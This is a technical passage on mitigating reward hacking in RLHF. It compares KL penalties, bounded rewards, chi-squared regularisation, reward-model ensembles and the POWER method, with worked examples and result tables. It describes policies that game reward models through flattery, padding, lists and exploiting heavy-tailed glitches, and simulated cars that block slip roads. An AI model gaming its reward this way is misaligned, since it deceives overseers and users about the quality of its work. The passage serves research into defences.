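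The usual restraint is the KL penalty. Raising its coefficient $\beta$ shrinks the effect of every difference in score, so it weakens every artifact, including those that nobody has noticed, but it also weakens good features.

The reward model again gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.4 for an artifact, here flattery. The starting policy answers correctly half the time and flatters the user in one answer out of five, and the flattery is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

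| KL coefficient β | Correct answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 36% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 93% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 prevents most of the extra flattery but leaves 12% of answers wrong. No setting gives both high accuracy and little flattery, because $\beta$ doesn't change the relative weight the reward model gives them.

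The trade-off is less severe when training has already optimised the reward too hard. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but increased how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Most of the extra reward under the weaker penalty didn't reflect better answers.

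### How a policy can hack without moving far

The KL penalty is based on the assumption that a policy close to its starting point can't do much harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this assumption fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

Suppose ordinary answers score about zero, but the starting policy has a 1 in $t^2$ chance of writing a worthless glitch that scores $t$ points. It then writes a 1,000-point glitch once in a million answers. If training raises that to 1% of answers, the average reward rises to 10, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08. For comparison, best-of-64 sampling has a divergence of about 3.2. With a million-point glitch, one answer in 100,000 is enough for the same average reward, and the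 divergence falls to 0.00015. With ever more extreme glitches, the policy can therefore reach any average reward with almost no KL penalty, while nearly all its answers stay the same.

This doesn't work with light-tailed errors. If the chance of a glitch worth $t$ points were $e^{-t}$, raising the average to 10 would require a divergence of about 10 for either glitch. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if true reward has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

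The heavy-tail theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The researchers think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated, but found none that would be useful to a policy. Writing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13.

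Light-tailed errors aren't enough, because a reward model's errors usually depend on the quality of the answer. If the errors average zero at every level of quality but are large for mediocre answers and absent for excellent ones, the highest scores may go to mediocre answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under optimisation even though open reward models look light-tailed.

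### Bounding the reward

Capping the reward removes the heavy-tail problem, since no glitch can then earn a million points. But the cap can cause errors if extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

Fu and colleagues bound the reward with the logistic function, as Group Relative Reward Rescaling does for chat scores:

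$$\hat r(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer from the starting policy. The result is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the new answer beats the reference. Improving an answer's lead from 0 to 1 point raises the reward by 0.23, but improving it from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.03. The policy therefore has little reason to pursue very high scores, which are the least reliable. In their experiments, the estimate tracked a judge's actual win rates up to about 0.8 and then became a poor guide.

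The function preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change which response best-of-N sampling picks. It also lets a model gain reward from artifacts near the start of training, when the function's slope is steepest.

The main experiment compared several defences on the small Gemma model after one pass through the training data. DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's answers to AlpacaEval prompts against the starting policy's.

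| Reward used for PPO | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unmodified | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| *ODIN* | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Logistic function | 70.8% | 1,207 |

*ODIN*, which removes length from the reward, produced the longest answers. Controlling for length evidently offers little protection once a policy is producing nonsense. However, Fu and colleagues ran *ODIN* themselves with a KL coefficient of only 0.005, and it did much better in its own, carefully tuned experiments. The table therefore shows which defences still work under very strong optimisation, not which would work best in a well-tuned system.

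The benefits were smaller elsewhere. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unmodified reward and ended near 62% with the bounded one, so bounding slowed the hacking but didn't stop it. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no sustained hacking with either reward, and the unmodified reward finished slightly ahead under GRPO, at 84% against 81%. The researchers acknowledge that bounding hardly improves the best policy reached during training. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

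### Regularising where the policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the reward but change the penalty. Their method builds on their definition of reward hacking, in which optimisation breaks the correlation between measured and true reward that held under the starting policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a good proxy under normal driving, because faster traffic means shorter journeys. When the researchers optimised it, the cars blocked the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

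The correlation broke down because the policy reached situations that rarely occur in normal driving. Let $\rho$ be the correlation under the starting policy, $\Delta$ the change in an average reward since then, and $\sigma$ that reward's standard deviation under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{measured}}}{\sigma_{\text{measured}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

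where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between what the new policy does and what the starting policy did. If $\rho = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and the measured reward has risen by one standard deviation, true reward must have risen by at least half of one. If the policy moved further for the same gain, so that $\chi^2 = 4$, true reward could have fallen.

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does. When a policy makes a behaviour 1,000 times more common, that behaviour is weighted by 999 under chi-squared and by $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, under KL. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 for both glitches instead of shrinking towards zero. Chi-squared would also fail if the errors had an even heavier tail.

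The second change is to compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its choices in each one. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the measured reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. If the penalty compares only actions, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the starting policy. But these differences accumulate, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the distribution of states, here the glucose levels, detects this directly. Nobody can calculate that distribution exactly, so the researchers estimate the divergence from the output of a classifier trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the starting policy's.

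They tested these penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
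| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than it began. The KL penalty on actions prevented that almost everywhere, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators it did so by leaving the policy roughly where it started. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward.

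The gain for the language model was small. In a single exchange, the whole answer counts as one action, so penalising states adds nothing and only the change from KL to chi-squared matters. Laidlaw and colleagues expect states to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to trust a high score only when several reward models agree on it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

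An ensemble combines its members' scores, for instance by taking their average and subtracting their standard deviation. If one of five members gives an answer 3 points and the others give it 0, the average is 0.6, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the combined score is −0.6. An answer that gets 1 point from every member has a combined score of 1, so it ranks higher.

In a test of best-of-N on summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries picked by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so its errors may overlap with those of the ensembles.

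But if all five members give an answer 3 points because it is a list, their standard deviation is zero and the answer keeps its full score. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that ensembles failed to prevent. In a dialogue task, lists rose from about 8% of answers in the preference data to roughly 50% after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. The members had learned the same associations from the same data and extrapolated them in the same direction.

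Pretraining several reward models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later methods that reduce the compute by letting the models share most of a network or by averaging their weights into one model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such designs vary only the fine-tuning, which makes the models less diverse. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the averaged model prevented collapse at first, but its win rate declined during a second pass through the data.

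### Pessimism where data is thin

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two errors that arise when preference data contains too few comparisons of a particular kind. A poor answer can look good because it won a rare comparison by luck, and a good answer can look bad because it lost one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a poor answer whose true reward is 1 point lower than a good one's still has a 27% chance of winning a single comparison.

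When two answers have been compared only once, DPO's loss keeps falling as the winner gains probability, even if it won by chance and whatever the value of $\beta$. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three possible answers in which DPO has roughly a 10% chance of producing a policy that scores at least 0.15 points below the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens at every strength of the KL penalty, even though the data covers the best answer well.

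Their method, POWER, looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. In its practical form, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w|x)+1}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi(y_l|x)+1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The first part makes the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one, as DPO does, but measures probability per token. The second part trains the policy to imitate the preferred answers, which keeps it from putting much weight on answers that rarely appear in the data. The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of this pessimism.

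POWER still doesn't protect a good answer that lost by bad luck, so the researchers add dynamic labels. Each comparison starts with a label of 1 for its recorded winner, and the label gradually moves to the value at which the comparison would stop changing the policy. If the starting policy implies a 20% chance that C beats A, and C won their only comparison, the label drifts from 1 towards 0.2 in the simplest version of the method. When a pair is rare, the label reaches that value before the policy has changed much. A common pair changes the policy faster, so the policy learns the recorded preference before the label cancels it. The theory relies on how often the same two answers are compared, but nearly every pair in text data is unique, so its guarantee may not carry over directly to language models.

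The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on two sets of prompts, using either existing answers or answers the model had written itself. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, including those for the length-regularised DPO of Park and colleagues and for SimPO, which measures probability per token but has no pessimistic term.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing answers | HelpSteer2, own answers | UltraFeedback, existing answers | UltraFeedback, own answers |
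|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 11.0 | 33.7 | 18.7 | 44.1 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

POWER with dynamic labels did best in all four settings. Part of its lead over DPO probably comes from dividing by length, since SimPO, which also divides by length, achieved about half of that lead on HelpSteer2's existing answers. Rashidinejad and Tian chose to divide by length partly to discourage long answers, so their broad defence includes a length control. Dynamic labels added two to four points, which is better evidence than the lead over DPO that it helps to distrust comparisons with little coverage in the data.

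### Breadth and precision

A length penalty can remove an unwanted bonus without changing the reward for correctness. Restraining the policy is less precise, because it also limits gains in correctness, but it holds back artifacts that no penalty names. In the flattery example, a penalty of exactly 0.4 points per flattering answer would keep flattery at 20% even when $\beta$ is 0.1, and over 99% of answers would be correct. The penalty would not reduce a second artifact, which only a higher $\beta$ would hold back.

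Direct comparisons are scarce. The named-artifact controls did badly in the two tables that include them: *ODIN* collapsed, and length-regularised DPO never beat ordinary DPO. Both tables come from researchers testing their own competing method. They reported overall quality and length but didn't report whether flattery or unearned confidence had increased.

There is a good case for combining the two approaches. Ensembles are weakest against errors that all their members share, such as overvaluing lists and length, but these errors are often easy to notice and measure. A developer can penalise them by name and leave the less predictable errors to the ensemble. Bounding also works with a corrected reward model, since it changes only the final score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that better reward models and a KL penalty complement each other, and that ensembles gave more reward for the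 same divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem implies that correcting the reward should allow a looser restraint on the policy. The recommended penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the reward's correlation with the true reward. If removing a length bias raised $\rho$ from 0.8 to 0.95 and left the spread of the scores unchanged, the penalty would fall by almost half, and the policy could move further from its starting point with the same protection. An overcorrection that lowered $\rho$ would require a stronger penalty.
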